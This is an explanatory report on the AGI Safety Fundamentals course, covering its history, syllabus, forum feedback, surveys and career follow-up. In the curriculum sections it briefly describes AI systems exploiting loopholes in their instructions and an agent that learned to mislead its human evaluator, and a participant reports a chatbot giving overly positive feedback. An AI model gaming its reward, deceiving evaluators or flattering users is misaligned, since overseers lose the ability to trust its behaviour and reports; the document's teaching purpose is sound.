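# What participants and facilitators said about the AGI Safety Fundamentals course

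## How the course began and how it was run

AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) is a free, part-time online course on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and on the research and policy work that might reduce them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI whose cognitive skills carry over to a wide range of tasks, including tasks outside its training. The course has an alignment track, about making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and a governance track, about policy and institutions. Participants read a few texts each week and then discuss them in a cohort of about five to eight people with one facilitator, who leads the discussion but does not lecture. EA Cambridge started the course in 2021. It is a local group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Organisers of the early rounds founded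 the nonprofit BlueDot Impact in 2022 to run the course, and renamed the course AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF) in 2023. By BlueDot Impact's count, more than 10,000 people had taken its courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity by 2026.

### A reading group that newcomers left

In 2020, the only regular activity in Cambridge for people interested in AI safety was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Jamie Bernardi, who ran a reading group of this kind before the course, recalled in *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields* (Jamie B, 2024) that attendance stayed low and that many people came once, could not follow the conversation and did not return. Experienced members kept explaining the same basic concepts, and newcomers could not tell whether they needed to know machine learning to take part.

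In November 2020, Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the university, and Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum. As Bernardi remembers it, the two of them wanted only an onboarding course for the reading group.

An earlier project called RAISE had tried to build an online course on AI safety and failed. It spent about two years on the course, first with volunteers and then with paid staff, and closed in 2019 after two funders turned it down. In November 2021 its founder added a note to the *RAISE post-mortem*, puzzled that the Cambridge course looked likely to succeed. The founder could not explain this mainly by more money or more senior people. The Cambridge organisers had used existing texts, while RAISE had tried to write its own. Ngo's explanation was partly that he had copied the format of effective altruism's university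 programmes and had no time to write much new material. He also thought it had helped to start from a specific group of people with a problem and make the smallest thing that would solve it.

### The rounds from 2021 to 2023

The pilot ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world took it in two cohorts of five, one under Ngo and the other under Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. They joined to try out the readings and learn to facilitate later rounds.

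Ngo then revised the curriculum heavily, and in late May 2021 EA Cambridge opened applications online. Erwan expected about 50 applications, but roughly 260 people applied (the organisers' counts differ by ten), perhaps partly because much of the world was under lockdown. EA Cambridge accepted 168 and found 28 facilitators, five of whom led two cohorts each. The organisers ranked participants by their machine learning skills, knowledge of AI safety and career stage, and grouped people of similar rank together. The cohorts met for seven weeks in July and August.

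The next round, from January to March 2022, was about twice the size. *2022 AI Alignment Course* (BlueDot Impact, 2024) reports 450 applications, 342 offers and a cost of roughly £440 per student for the alignment track. Two organisers spent two weeks evaluating applications, and one worked full-time for three months on logistics. They struggled to find enough facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people they knew. Participants got a static list of readings, and facilitators got a few open-ended prompts. Nobody knew who was doing the reading. Facilitators could record attendance on a form after each session but mostly ignored it, so there is no dependable attendance record for this round, whose graduates BlueDot later traced.

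Sources number these rounds differently, so dates identify them more reliably. The organisers at the time called the early 2022 course the third round. BlueDot's 2024 review calls it the second iteration, and the timeline on BlueDot's website lists a "first AI safety course", with 400 participants, under 2022.

Bernardi had meant to run the course alongside his own research. As demand grew, the courses soon crowded the research out, he wrote in *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), an article for his old college's magazine. In August 2022 he, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. They had also run a course on alternative proteins, and they wanted an organisation that only ran courses.

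BlueDot ran the alignment track again from February to April 2023 and the governance track from July to September. The name changed in June. According to BlueDot Impact, the organisers were still not tracking attendance at the start of 2023. By the end of the year they had built a website where participants ticked off readings and a video system that logged who came to each session. BlueDot later folded the AI Safety Fundamentals site into its own, so the course has had at least three public names.

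### A week on the course

In early 2022, week 2 of the alignment track covered goals and misalignment. Participants had to finish four core readings before the session: a blog post about AI systems that exploited loopholes in their instructions, the introduction to a paper on how trained systems acquire goals, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and two sections of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. Ngo listed a reading time for each, and the total was just under two hours. Participants also chose one of two written exercises. Those who had time, or who had already read the core readings, could do further readings.

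Then the cohort met for an hour and a half, usually by video call. The facilitator could draw on a list of prompts. In the late 2022 edition, Ngo suggested asking how far humans are misaligned with evolution, and when it is useful to describe a chess program as having the goal of winning. He warned participants that most of them would find some of the readings confusing, and said the discussion groups existed to clear this up.

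Participants had four weeks after the last discussion to do a project, which the organisers then called a capstone. It was optional in summer 2021. In later guidance, Ngo asked for at least ten hours of work and offered three broad kinds of project: technical practice, such as training a neural network or reimplementing a paper; a summary or critique of existing work; or exploratory work, such as looking for an unknown quirk in a language model. Participants presented their projects to their cohort, whether or not they had finished. The course did not try to teach programming or machine learning, and Ngo pointed people elsewhere if they mainly wanted those skills.

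### What the alignment track covered

The syllabus kept the same overall structure through 2022. The first half explained why some researchers worry about AGI, and the second half covered proposed technical solutions. Most of the changes were in the later weeks.

| Week | Early 2022 | Edition of late 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (optional) | Introduction to machine learning | Unchanged |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Unchanged |
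| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Unchanged |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Unchanged |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Unchanged |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks for outer alignment | Decomposing tasks for better supervision |
| 6 | Other paradigms: interpretability and agent foundations | Interpretability |
| 7 | AI governance | Agent foundations, AI governance, careers |
| 8 (four weeks later) | Projects | Unchanged |

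Week 2 introduced the distinction between outer and inner alignment, on which much of the rest of the course depends. Outer alignment is the problem of making the reward used to train a system match what its designers want, which is hard for complex tasks. Inner alignment is the problem that, even with the right reward, the system may learn some other goal that correlated with the reward during training. In his notes, Ngo points out that a trained system does not use its reward function while it acts, so its motives need not match that function exactly. He compares this with evolution, which left humans caring directly about proxies for genetic fitness.

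The main technique in week 4 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a system's behaviour, and training pushes the system towards behaviour they judge favourably, often using a second model trained to predict their judgements. RLHF can reward a good solution that nobody had thought of, but it can also reward behaviour that only looks good to the people judging. One of the assigned papers describes an agent that learned to mislead its evaluator.

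Week 5 covered scalable oversight, meaning methods that let humans supervise AI on work they could not easily check unaided. Iterated amplification breaks a hard task into pieces that a person can evaluate and trains the AI on the combined result. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Participants tried a toy version of debate with each other during the session. Ngo acknowledged that these methods had less of a track record on existing problems than the week 4 techniques, though he thought there were stronger reasons to expect them to scale. By the February 2023 round, the course had expanded this material to two weeks, according to the week list in a participant's notes, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*.

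Interpretability is the attempt to understand how a neural network works by examining its internals, such as single neurons and the circuits that connect them. In early 2022 the course covered it in week 6 alongside other work, and by the end of the year it was the only topic that week.

Agent foundations, by contrast, became optional. This is theoretical research on what goals, agency and optimisation are, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, has done most of it. In the late-2022 edition it took up a third of week 7, and Ngo noted that researchers disagree about how relevant it is to systems based on deep learning. In the February 2023 round, governance was the default topic for week 7 and agent foundations was an alternative.

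### How the governance track grew

The course had no governance curriculum at first. Some applicants in summer 2021 wanted one, so the organisers put together a short reading list that replaced the last three weeks of the alignment syllabus for the governance cohorts. Those cohorts spent the first four weeks on the same technical material as everyone else. Only three of the 28 facilitators had a policy focus.

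A full curriculum followed within months. The announcement in late 2021, *AI Governance Course*, argued that the field had no introduction that could serve many people while offering breadth, depth, context, accountability and career information. The new track had eight weeks of readings and facilitated discussions, plus speaker sessions and a four-week capstone, and took about two to four hours a week. It first ran in early 2022, alongside the alignment track. By the July to September 2023 round, BlueDot asked for around five hours a week and grouped participants by policy experience. A participant's notes, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, record that the last week of readings in that round was about careers, with separate guides to AI policy work in the United States, in Europe and on China.

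### Two early objections

Bernardi reports that some people criticised the course when it started. One objection was that people could already learn about AI safety from the source materials. Many researchers had entered the field by working through those texts on their own, and some of them suspected that any serious newcomer could do the same. Bernardi finds it plausible that someone willing to do this was likely to make a good researcher, and he admits that there were few places for large numbers of graduates to go next. But he argues that a curriculum saves time even for the ablest people, and that without one they may never come across the most important ideas. He adds that the field would need more people at some point, and that outsiders can criticise existing work or see what is missing only once somebody has laid it out.

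Part of his case is that the alternatives were bad. The usual advice in 2020, he writes, was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and to talk to researchers. Beginners could not tell the seminal posts from the poorly thought-out ones. The conversations used up researchers' time and favoured people who were not afraid of looking foolish.

A commenter under the essay was surprised by this, because MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the careers charity 80,000 Hours had all had public reading guides since at least 2017. The commenter had used CHAI's and found it very useful, but another reader had never heard of two of the three. Bernardi's picture of 2020 is therefore too bleak, but his point about visibility still holds. The commenter also concluded that at least part of the trouble was that too few people knew of the guides.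 The commenter thought the course was great but saw the same problem recurring, since most of the people they had given career advice did not know that the AISF curriculum could be read without enrolling.

The other criticism was that the course would draw attention to AGI and so inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thinks this was a reasonable worry before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people had considered that AGI might be within reach. He responds that most applicants expressed a genuine interest in safety, and that after ChatGPT the news was so full of AGI that one more course could hardly add to the attention. The applicants' statements are weak evidence, because people applying to a safety course have an obvious reason to say they care about safety. The point about the news doesn't apply to the three rounds that finished before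 ChatGPT's release. Bernardi accepts that he did not satisfy everyone.

The first objection amounts to a claim about what participants would have done without the course. The evidence on that, and on how good the course was, consists of signed posts and comments by people who took or facilitated it, surveys and career follow-ups by the organisers and by local groups, and the ratings, interviews and attendance records that BlueDot collected in 2024.

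## What individual participants and facilitators wrote on the forums

Some participants and facilitators wrote about the course afterwards on public forums, mostly in short comments. The comments explain why someone valued one part of the course or struggled with another. They are a poor guide to how common a view was, because people choose whether to post, and those who dropped out have little reason to.

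### A thread in May 2023

Clifford (2023) started *Thread* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, to ask people who had taken the alignment track what they had learnt and whether it had been worth the time. Clifford had just finished the course and had really enjoyed it. Four other participants answered over the next five days, and all five, including Clifford, were positive about the course. The sample is skewed towards people who liked the course, because Clifford had enjoyed it and the others chose to reply. Dewi Erwan, an organiser, posted a thank-you on the second day, so the last three to comment could see that an organiser was reading. None of the five named an employer, and the sample is even narrower if some of them were colleagues.

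They mostly gained an overview of the field. Clifford had a much better sense of the current approaches to alignment, what people were working on and how underdeveloped the field was. Michel now knew the vocabulary, the main threat scenarios and the rough types of solution, which made it easier to place new facts. Michel also felt more confident asking questions of people who knew more, and could better tell when prominent people disagreed. JP Addison found reading about AI richer, like looking at an ecosystem through a better pair of glasses. Sarah Cheng thought the course was great for learning about the problems in alignment and the proposed solutions.

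Clifford had also asked whether the course had affected people's plans. Nobody described a new job or project. Clifford came closest, reporting much more motivation to work on making AI go well, mainly because the course had made the problem more concrete. Clifford added that it was hard to separate this from the effect of recent events, which is fair given how much AI was in the news by then.

Two of the five wanted more discussion of whether AI is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Cheng had hoped for more arguments on both sides, but the course had few, so it did not change her mind much. Michel wanted more counter-arguments to the usual case for AI risk, and had heard that a group at Stanford had added some to its version of the curriculum. Two people are not many, but the February 2023 syllabus supports their complaint, since it had no week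 set aside for objections.

Michel also found some weeks a bit weak for someone who only wanted an overview. Michel's example was adversarial techniques for scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems, which took up a whole week in the February 2023 round. Michel thought people probably did not need to know about these techniques to assess the risk. Michel and Cheng seem to have joined partly to work out how worried to be, but the course was better suited to people who already accepted that there was a problem and wanted to know what researchers were doing about it.

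Lizka, another participant, similarly suspected that the course's structure might be jarring for people who did not know the overall shape of the argument for existential risk, and she found its beginning somewhat abrupt. But her own start was unusual, because she moved between cohorts in the first weeks and often skipped the short introductory notes on the course website, which she later thought would have given her helpful context. She also worried that some of the approaches seemed outdated, though she did not name any. She finished with fairly broad confusions that she still hoped to resolve.

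Most of the thread's practical advice came from Lizka. She usually spent two to three hours preparing for a session, and occasionally five, although the core readings took an estimated 80 to 110 minutes. She used the extra time to read related texts and look for weaknesses in the assigned ones. She saw no diminishing returns, though she admitted she did not always do all the readings carefully. Next time she would read more than 24 hours ahead and arrange with the facilitator to send in questions early. She would also start a document for notes and questions in the first week, because she had started hers late and had nothing from the early sessions.

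She also recommended using a chatbot as a tutor. When a text was hard to follow, she gave Anthropic's Claude some context, explained the idea in her own words or with an analogy, and asked it to correct her. Its feedback was too positive and missed some things, but it often restated her explanation in more technical terms, which helped her a lot. She thought it did well partly because the material was introductory and not specific to AI safety.

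Michel recommended spaced repetition (reviewing material at growing intervals) and writing up one's thoughts so that knowledgeable people can find flaws in them. Michel regretted not arranging stronger accountability and not speaking up more in discussions, where there was a chance to be wrong. Lizka had taken the chance to be wrong in discussions and counted it among the main things she got out of the course.

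### How much of the value is in the readings?

Four days after Clifford's thread began, Stein-Perlman (2023), in *AI strategy career pipeline*, complained that new researchers had very few ways into AI governance. Three organisations were not running summer research programmes that year, as far as Stein-Perlman knew, and AGISF had not run its governance course in a while.

Will Aldred, who had moved into AI governance from nuclear weapons research, answered that people did not need to wait for the next round. Aldred had facilitated in the governance course in early 2022 and in other online programmes, and estimated that the curriculum provided about 90% of the course's value. Aldred therefore advised anyone who wanted to learn to start working through it alone, and thought this advice held even if the true figure was only 50%. Aldred would have been very surprised if many former participants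 put the figure below 50%.

*Interested in EA/longtermist research careers?* (Aird, 2022), a list of career resources, suggested taking the governance track, or working through some or all of the curriculum independently when the course was not running. In a comment, a governance participant strongly agreed and attributed more than 95% of the value they had got to the reading. They wanted to encourage people to see self-study as something they could simply do, and did not mean to criticise the discussions.

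The two figures may not be independent, because some facilitators had taken the course first and the same person could have written both comments. Neither estimate came from a measurement. Aldred also warned that the discussions and support might have improved since early 2022. Facilitators in that round had only a few open-ended prompts to work from, which left room for improvement.

A bigger difficulty is that even if 90% of the value comes from the readings, a person studying alone may not get 90% of it, because they may not do the readings. Suppose the course is worth 100 points to someone, 90 of them from the readings. A person who finishes all the readings alone loses 10 points by not enrolling, while a person who gives up halfway, but would have finished with a group, loses 55.

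In her comment on Clifford's thread, Lizka listed accountability for doing the readings as the first benefit. In Aldred's terms, most of the value she got might still have come from the curriculum, but the weekly session seems to have got her to read it.

In the sessions, when Lizka used the wrong terminology or said things that made no sense, somebody would also correct her, which the texts could not do. She found that this helped her build a more coherent picture and notice gaps she had not known were there. A person reading alone can be confidently wrong for weeks. A chatbot can now provide some of this correction, as one already did for Lizka in 2023, but nobody notices if the person using it stops reading. She added that facilitators probably matter a lot.

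Self-study suited some people. MattThinks, a commenter who had recently worked through the public reading list alone, rated many of its resources very highly. Another reader worked through the alignment curriculum between July and early September 2022 alongside an unrelated full-time job, and published summaries of most of the core readings. This reader did have people to talk to, since the summaries began as posts in a Slack channel and the reader thanked five people for discussing the curriculum. Successes like these are also more likely to be posted on a forum than failures, because few people write about quitting partway through. Ngo intended the curriculum to work with or without a discussion group, and invited people reading independently to apply to join the course's Slack community.

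Mitchell Reynolds was a participant in 2021, then a paid facilitator with one cohort in 2022 and another in 2023. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, he explains that he facilitated to firm up his own understanding, keep up with research, practise explaining the subject, and meet people who hoped to work in AI safety and might become future colleagues. Most participants were technical, and he expected that some would end up at large technology companies, perhaps making AI more capable. He thought they should know about safety too. People don't make contacts with future colleagues through a reading list, but a facilitator who wants to build a network has more reason than most participants to value those contacts.

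Reynolds's notes also show that a solitary project can easily stall, even for someone with thousands of hours of training in AI and machine learning who was leading a cohort through the same material. He set out to condense about 30 hours of readings and discussions into a 30-minute read. He wrote up the first three weeks himself, used a summary headed "ChatGPT" for much of week 4, and left only headings for weeks 5 and 6.

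The advice to work alone has less support for study after the course. In *How to upskill in AI Safety after AGISF*, ojorgensen wrote that people widely accepted the course as the start of the pipeline, but that the community did not clearly signpost how to get from there to being able to contribute. ojorgensen ranked ways of studying more advanced resources, from best to worst: in person with a mentor, online with a mentor, in person without one, online without one and, far behind, alone. The ranking was a guess, and ojorgensen was unsure how much a mentor adds to a group of enthusiastic peers, especially for some kinds of engineering. Introductory texts may well be easier to study alone than advanced ones.

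Aldred's advice is strongest in the situation that prompted it. In May 2023 the alternative to reading alone was to wait for the next round, and anyone who started reading could still apply when it opened. Three days after Aldred gave the advice, Jamie Bernardi replied that BlueDot would launch another governance course within a week, and it ran from July. The case for skipping the course altogether is weaker and depends on whether a person will keep reading without a group.

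BlueDot has since answered the same question about its later AGI strategy course, whose materials are also free online. In *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*, BlueDot Impact says the reason to apply is access to a community of more than 8,000 people, along with grants and one-to-one advice. These benefits differ from those Lizka described, and the claim comes from an organisation recruiting applicants.

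### Ideas the syllabus left out

Stein-Perlman replied to Aldred that AGISF had not updated its governance curriculum much and that nobody had made and shared a better one. Outdated readings are a serious fault if nearly all the value is in the readings. But the complaint soon became much weaker, because nearly half of the 40 or so core items that Reynolds lists in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* date from 2023. All four readings on standards and regulations do, including a paper on regulating the most advanced AI models and another on testing models for extreme risks.

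On the alignment side, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use, listed ideas that the course seemed to lack. The commenter had only skimmed the curriculum again and expected some of the list to be wrong. It included:

- **The limits of intelligence.** Participants needed better intuitions for how smart a superintelligence could be, and the arguments that intelligence has no upper limit.
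- **Complexity of value.** An AI that satisfies a person's urges and immediate desires may still be far from one that the person would trust to act on its own.
- **How strange optimisation is.** The commenter had learnt this from examples such as an antenna designed by a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection. The course's post about AI systems exploiting loopholes had never got the idea across to them.
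- **Security mindset.** This is the habit of assuming that a system will fail and looking for the way it will happen.
- **Handing the problem on.** The commenter had taken from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano the idea of leaving as much of the problem as possible to systems smarter than oneself.
- **The scale of the future.** Thinking about how much a civilisation could eventually do had strongly influenced the commenter's picture of the goals an AI might have.
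- **Civilizational inadequacy.** This is the idea that humanity at large often responds badly to big challenges. The commenter thought that disagreement about it explained much of the disagreement about what to do about AI, and that the course did not cover it at all.

Parts of the list overlap with the course. The course taught Christiano's iterated amplification, and using each aligned AI to help build a slightly smarter one is close to the idea of handing the problem on. The 2023 governance readings included Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, which touches on whether society is coping. But the commenter was mostly asking for intuitions, and assigning a text doesn't always give readers those. The post about loopholes, for example, had not worked for this reader.

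Michel and Cheng wanted a fuller debate about whether AI is an existential risk. Most of the LessWrong commenter's additions, though, would have strengthened one side of that debate, by showing why a very capable AI might be hard to control and why society might not handle it well. A course with under two hours of core reading a week could not have added much of both sets of material without cutting some of the technical content, and Michel would have cut adversarial oversight first.

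In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a participant in that later course praises its push to turn ideas into a project but sees a blind spot about the Global South. The participant argues that many discussions of AGI strategy assume strong institutions, reliable infrastructure and coordinated governance, which many parts of the world lack. The 2023 governance track may have had the same weakness, since its career guides covered only the United States, Europe and China.

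### The removal of agent foundations

Agent foundations had been getting less attention in the alignment track since 2022, and BlueDot had dropped the topic by 2024. Partly because of this, one commenter on Bernardi's 2024 essay about educational courses was tempted to create a separate course on conceptual alignment (theoretical work on the alignment problem).

The same commenter called the removal quite reasonable, because slow theoretical work is less pressing if AGI is likely to arrive sooner. The commenter also imagined that most people on an introductory course would gain little from a week on the subject so early, and said it is a bad experience when much of a cohort is left wondering why they had to learn something.

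The proposed course was for people who had read LessWrong for years or seriously studied AI safety for a couple of months. They would already know the basic arguments and could go on to disputed questions, such as whether RLHF means outer alignment will be solved by default. Each week would have two sessions, one on the readings and one for participants to try out their own ideas on each other. The commenter expected people learning conceptual alignment to need more time to talk than beginners do, and so would not have attributed 95% of the value to the texts, at least for this material.

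Bernardi liked the experiment but had found open discussion sometimes less valuable, and preferred to give a group a few specific prompts or a question to settle. The commenter suggested using the end of the first session to choose questions for the second, so that people could look things up in between. Bernardi also advised asking three to five experts what they thought was most important in agent foundations before drafting a curriculum. The commenter agreed to ask them before showing a draft, so that the draft would not anchor their answers.

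In week 7 of the February 2023 round of the introductory course, Reynolds's cohort chose agent foundations over governance, though he would have preferred governance. One cohort's choice is only weak evidence against the commenter's view that most participants would gain little from the subject, but that view was also a guess.

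## Surveys, local versions and career follow-up

After the summer 2021 round, EA Cambridge asked participants to fill in a feedback form, so its results don't depend on who chose to post on a forum. About half of them replied (83 of 168). About 120 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions. Most of the replies probably came from people who had stayed to the end, since those who had stopped attending had little reason to fill in a form.

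### The summer 2021 survey

The people who replied liked the course, and some parts of it much more than others.

| Question or part of the course | Average score out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Likelihood of recommending the course | 8.5 |
| Facilitator | 8.4 |
| Discussions | 7.8 |
| Speaker events | 7.8 |
| Readings | 7.5 |
| Final project | 6.6 |
| Exercises | 5.7 |

Participants scored the discussions slightly above the readings. This is weak evidence against Aldred's estimate that the curriculum provided 90% of the value, because the gap is too small to mean much with 83 replies, and a quality score doesn't show how much a person would have lost without the readings or the discussions. Many participants also said they valued the weekly discussions for making them do the reading.

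The exercises did badly partly because facilitators never asked about them, so participants felt free to skip them. Most of the low scores for projects came from people who had not finished one. Many participants wanted more time, more support or a collaborator. One said it would have helped immensely to spend 15 minutes talking through an idea with a coordinator.

At the end of the course, participants put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68% on average, and recalled that it had been 57.5% beforehand. EA Cambridge reported this as a 10% increase, meaning about ten percentage points. It asked for both figures on the same form because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their commitment when they apply. The same people answered both questions, so dropouts cannot have produced the rise. But the earlier figure relies on memory, and people who have just spent seven weeks on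 a course may remember being less committed than they were.

Most participants also judged the course two to ten times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. This is hard to interpret without knowing what the alternative was. One participant would probably have had a bit more downtime, at least in the short term. Another had casually considered a career in AI safety for five years and finished the course more certain that it was not for them, a useful result that a rise in the average doesn't capture.

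The form also asked whether participants' concern about the risks of AI had changed. It had risen for 42%, stayed the same for 49% and fallen for 5%, and the other 4% were unsure. Those who were more concerned mentioned the variety of ways things could go wrong, the lack of concrete paths to safety and how few people were working on the problem. Those who were less concerned felt they understood the subject better and had noticed how much researchers disagreed. The course mostly presented the case for concern, so one would expect some rise whether or not that case is right. In 2021 Erwan wondered whether there should be a separate programme that weighed the arguments on both sides, something Michel and Cheng asked for in 2023.

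Participants often said they were still confused about iterated amplification and debate, inner and outer alignment, and mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal. The confusion about inner and outer alignment is the most worrying, because later weeks built on these concepts. EA Cambridge did not test participants' understanding, so the survey can't measure how much they learnt, although Erwan hoped to add such a check in later rounds.

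One participant complained that some of the governance material did not seem to convey actual knowledge and mostly repeated intuitions and open questions. The governance reading list was short, so the complaint is plausible. A few others found the readings as a whole too philosophical and wanted more about current machine learning.

Fifteen of the 28 facilitators filled in a separate form. On average, they had done 68% of the core readings before the course and spent 2.6 hours a week on it outside the sessions. They advised future facilitators to leave time for socialising at the start, ask participants what they wanted from the session, know the main blog posts and articles very well, and bring the group back when it went off on a tangent. Some had departed from the official guide and thought this had worked well. One method was to give participants about ten minutes to read the prompts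 and write their own, then vote on which to discuss. Another was to have each participant choose a week, summarise its readings and chair the discussion.

Erwan published a long list of mistakes and thought a proper team would have prevented many of them. A few cohorts lost all their participants, while others thrived. Erwan wanted to choose and train facilitators better and match participants more carefully, and thought the organisers should have acted sooner when people missed more than one session. Rescheduling was hard for cohorts spread across distant time zones, and the scheduling tool showed people in India only one hour of the day instead of all 24. The organisers did not explain the projects properly until about week 6. Their talk on how research leads to real-world change came near the end of the project period, too late to help most people choose a project.

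The application form asked vague, open questions, which some people answered at length and others in a sentence. Erwan thought this made admissions inconsistent and probably led the organisers to reject good applicants who wrote little. Organisers have no reason to invent failures, so the list is among the most dependable evidence from this round. It also covers people the survey probably missed, such as those whose cohorts collapsed.

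### Reading during the meeting at Harvard and MIT

Local groups could run the public curriculum however they liked. In *Who we are*, BlueDot Impact estimates that more than 100 groups worldwide have used its curricula for their own courses. Two student groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, changed the format because people weren't doing the reading.

The Harvard group had run the course in spring 2022 with readings to do at home. That autumn, both groups moved all the reading into two-hour meetings, where participants read one text in silence, discussed it and went on to the next. The organisers recommended printing the texts and having further readings ready for fast readers, because slow readers took about one and a half times as long. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the autumn programme ran for ten weeks. The version the organisers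 then published has eight meetings, mostly shorter texts, and no projects or governance.

The organisers thought that participants understood the texts better this way, perhaps because they no longer rushed through them just before the meeting, or because they could ask the facilitator straight away about anything confusing. Discussions also seemed better with the readings fresh in everyone's mind. However, facilitators had to watch the clock and sometimes cut a good discussion short to leave time for the next text. Participants also covered less, because each week took two hours, compared with about three and a half on the main course.

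These are the organisers' impressions from comparing two terms. Besides the reading format, they credited smooth organisation and selective admission. All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's subject, which few local groups could match.

Participants at Harvard rated the programme 8.6 out of 10. Their average score for how far they were considering a career in AI safety rose from 4.7 before the programme to 7.4 afterwards. The organisers warned that selection effects had probably caused part of this rise. About 40% of participants dropped out, and only about 45% answered the first survey and 65% the second.

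This distortion could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people start the course. The 40 who will leave have an average interest of 2 and the 60 who will stay have an average of 6.5, so the whole group averages 4.7. If the 60 who stay end at 7.4, their interest has risen by only 0.9 points, but comparing the two surveys gives a rise of 2.7. Nobody knows the real starting figure for those who stayed, so the true change could be anything from most of the reported rise to very little of it. The summer 2021 survey found a smaller shift, but its method avoids this problem.

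Across Harvard and MIT, more than 230 people applied and about 130 joined 13 groups, but only about 60 were still attending near the end of term. Reading during meetings ensured that everyone who came had read the text, but it didn't encourage people to come. MIT lost more people than Harvard, and the organisers suspected several causes, including a late start and the lack of an office. They also regretted leaving the recent work on interpretability until weeks 7 and 8, because many participants liked it best but many others had left by then. A commenter from Stanford wondered whether groups of about ten had been too large.

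The organisers did not know whether the format would work online, where most cohorts on the main course met. Silent reading on a video call may feel pointless, and people at home can easily get distracted.

### The course in three days

In June 2022, another small group went through the readings for weeks 1 to 7 of the alignment track in one long weekend. An organiser of the group had run Harvard's introductory programme on effective altruism. Usually five people were in the room, all of whom already knew something about AI safety. They met from about 9:15 am to 3:30 pm; they had planned to continue until 6 pm, but were too tired by 3 pm.

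They skimmed each text in a fifth of the time the curriculum suggested, then discussed it in small groups for about twice as long as they had spent reading. For a 20-minute reading, that meant four minutes of skimming and nine of discussion. After the last session, they had an hour and 45 minutes to go back to whatever had interested them most.

All five participants who stayed until the end said they got what they wanted, and they enjoyed the intense focus. The organisers thought students who were afraid to commit to weeks of meetings might agree to a weekend. Skimming kept people from spending a long time on ideas they already understood.

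Cramming the reading into a weekend meant covering it in less depth. One participant wanted more time to read, and the organisers accepted that nobody could understand every text properly. The organisers worried most that people would soon forget what they had crammed, but did not report checking later. They also thought a group like this needed at least one experienced person, because small misunderstandings could quickly build up. A weekend may suit people who already know the basic argument and want an overview of the field, but the experience of five such people is weak evidence of how beginners would do.

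### What the 2022 participants went on to do

Surveys taken at the end of a course can record only what people plan to do afterwards. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* covers 61 people who answered an AGISF survey question about their next steps. The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Many also mentioned further reading, a PhD or another degree, and only two said they would seek funding.

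BlueDot Impact followed up the 342 people who had been offered places on the alignment track in early 2022. From their application forms, which included a CV or LinkedIn profile, their experience in AI safety and their career plans, BlueDot judged that 18 (5%) were already working on AI safety when they were admitted. It then looked through their LinkedIn pages, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent them a survey in January 2024. It counted 123 people who were by then working on AI safety roughly full-time, or 36% of the 342 (BlueDot reports 37%).

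The count's clear advantage over the surveys is that it includes everyone admitted, even those who dropped out or never replied. People who left the course can only lower the percentage. But BlueDot had no reliable attendance record for the round, so it could not check whether those who attended most were also the most likely to enter the field.

BlueDot divides the 105 newcomers into two groups. Twenty had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, because they had other plans or none. BlueDot compared their old plans with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course. In its closing summary, however, BlueDot credits the course with all 20. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do more in them.

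At about £440 a place, the round cost about £150,000, or roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers and £7,500 for each of the 20. If "most" means only 11 of the 20, the figure is nearly £14,000. The course could be good value even if only two people owed their careers to it, because £75,000 for each might still be worth paying for decades of useful work. These figures exclude the participants' own time, which averaged 4.8 hours a week in the summer 2021 survey.

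The benefit to the other 85 is harder to estimate, because BlueDot does not say how much sooner they found their roles. The course added about seven years of work in total if it saved each of them a month, or 85 years if it saved each of them a year. In summer 2021, one participant expected that without the course they would have spent another year or two occasionally reading technical papers, and another thought it had brought their reading forward by months or years. These estimates are about reading, though, and participants who read the material sooner did not necessarily find jobs sooner.

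### How much of the change did the course cause?

BlueDot had no comparison group, so the rise from 18 to 123 includes everyone who would have entered the field anyway. AI safety organisations grew from roughly 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the course and the follow-up. Many of the 85 who already wanted to join would probably have found a way in without the course. The other 20 had at least been interested enough to apply for a course on AI safety, and some may have changed their plans because of news about AI.

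The size of the field is another reason to doubt the figure of 105. The organisations gained about 700 workers in three years, so a single round of one course would account for about one in seven of them. This is possible, since there were few other introductions to the field, but BlueDot may also have used a broader definition. A search for signs of work motivated by AI safety could include PhD students and independent researchers, most of whom would not appear in a count of staff at safety organisations.

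BlueDot was also judging its own results. Two of its founders had run the round, and BlueDot decided which careers counted and which of them to credit to the course. It does not report how many people answered the survey, and former participants may have been generous to the organisation that had taught them for free. BlueDot also needed good results to show donors, and BlueDot Impact's *Blog* lists a "Case for Support" for 2024 to 2026, published in June 2024.

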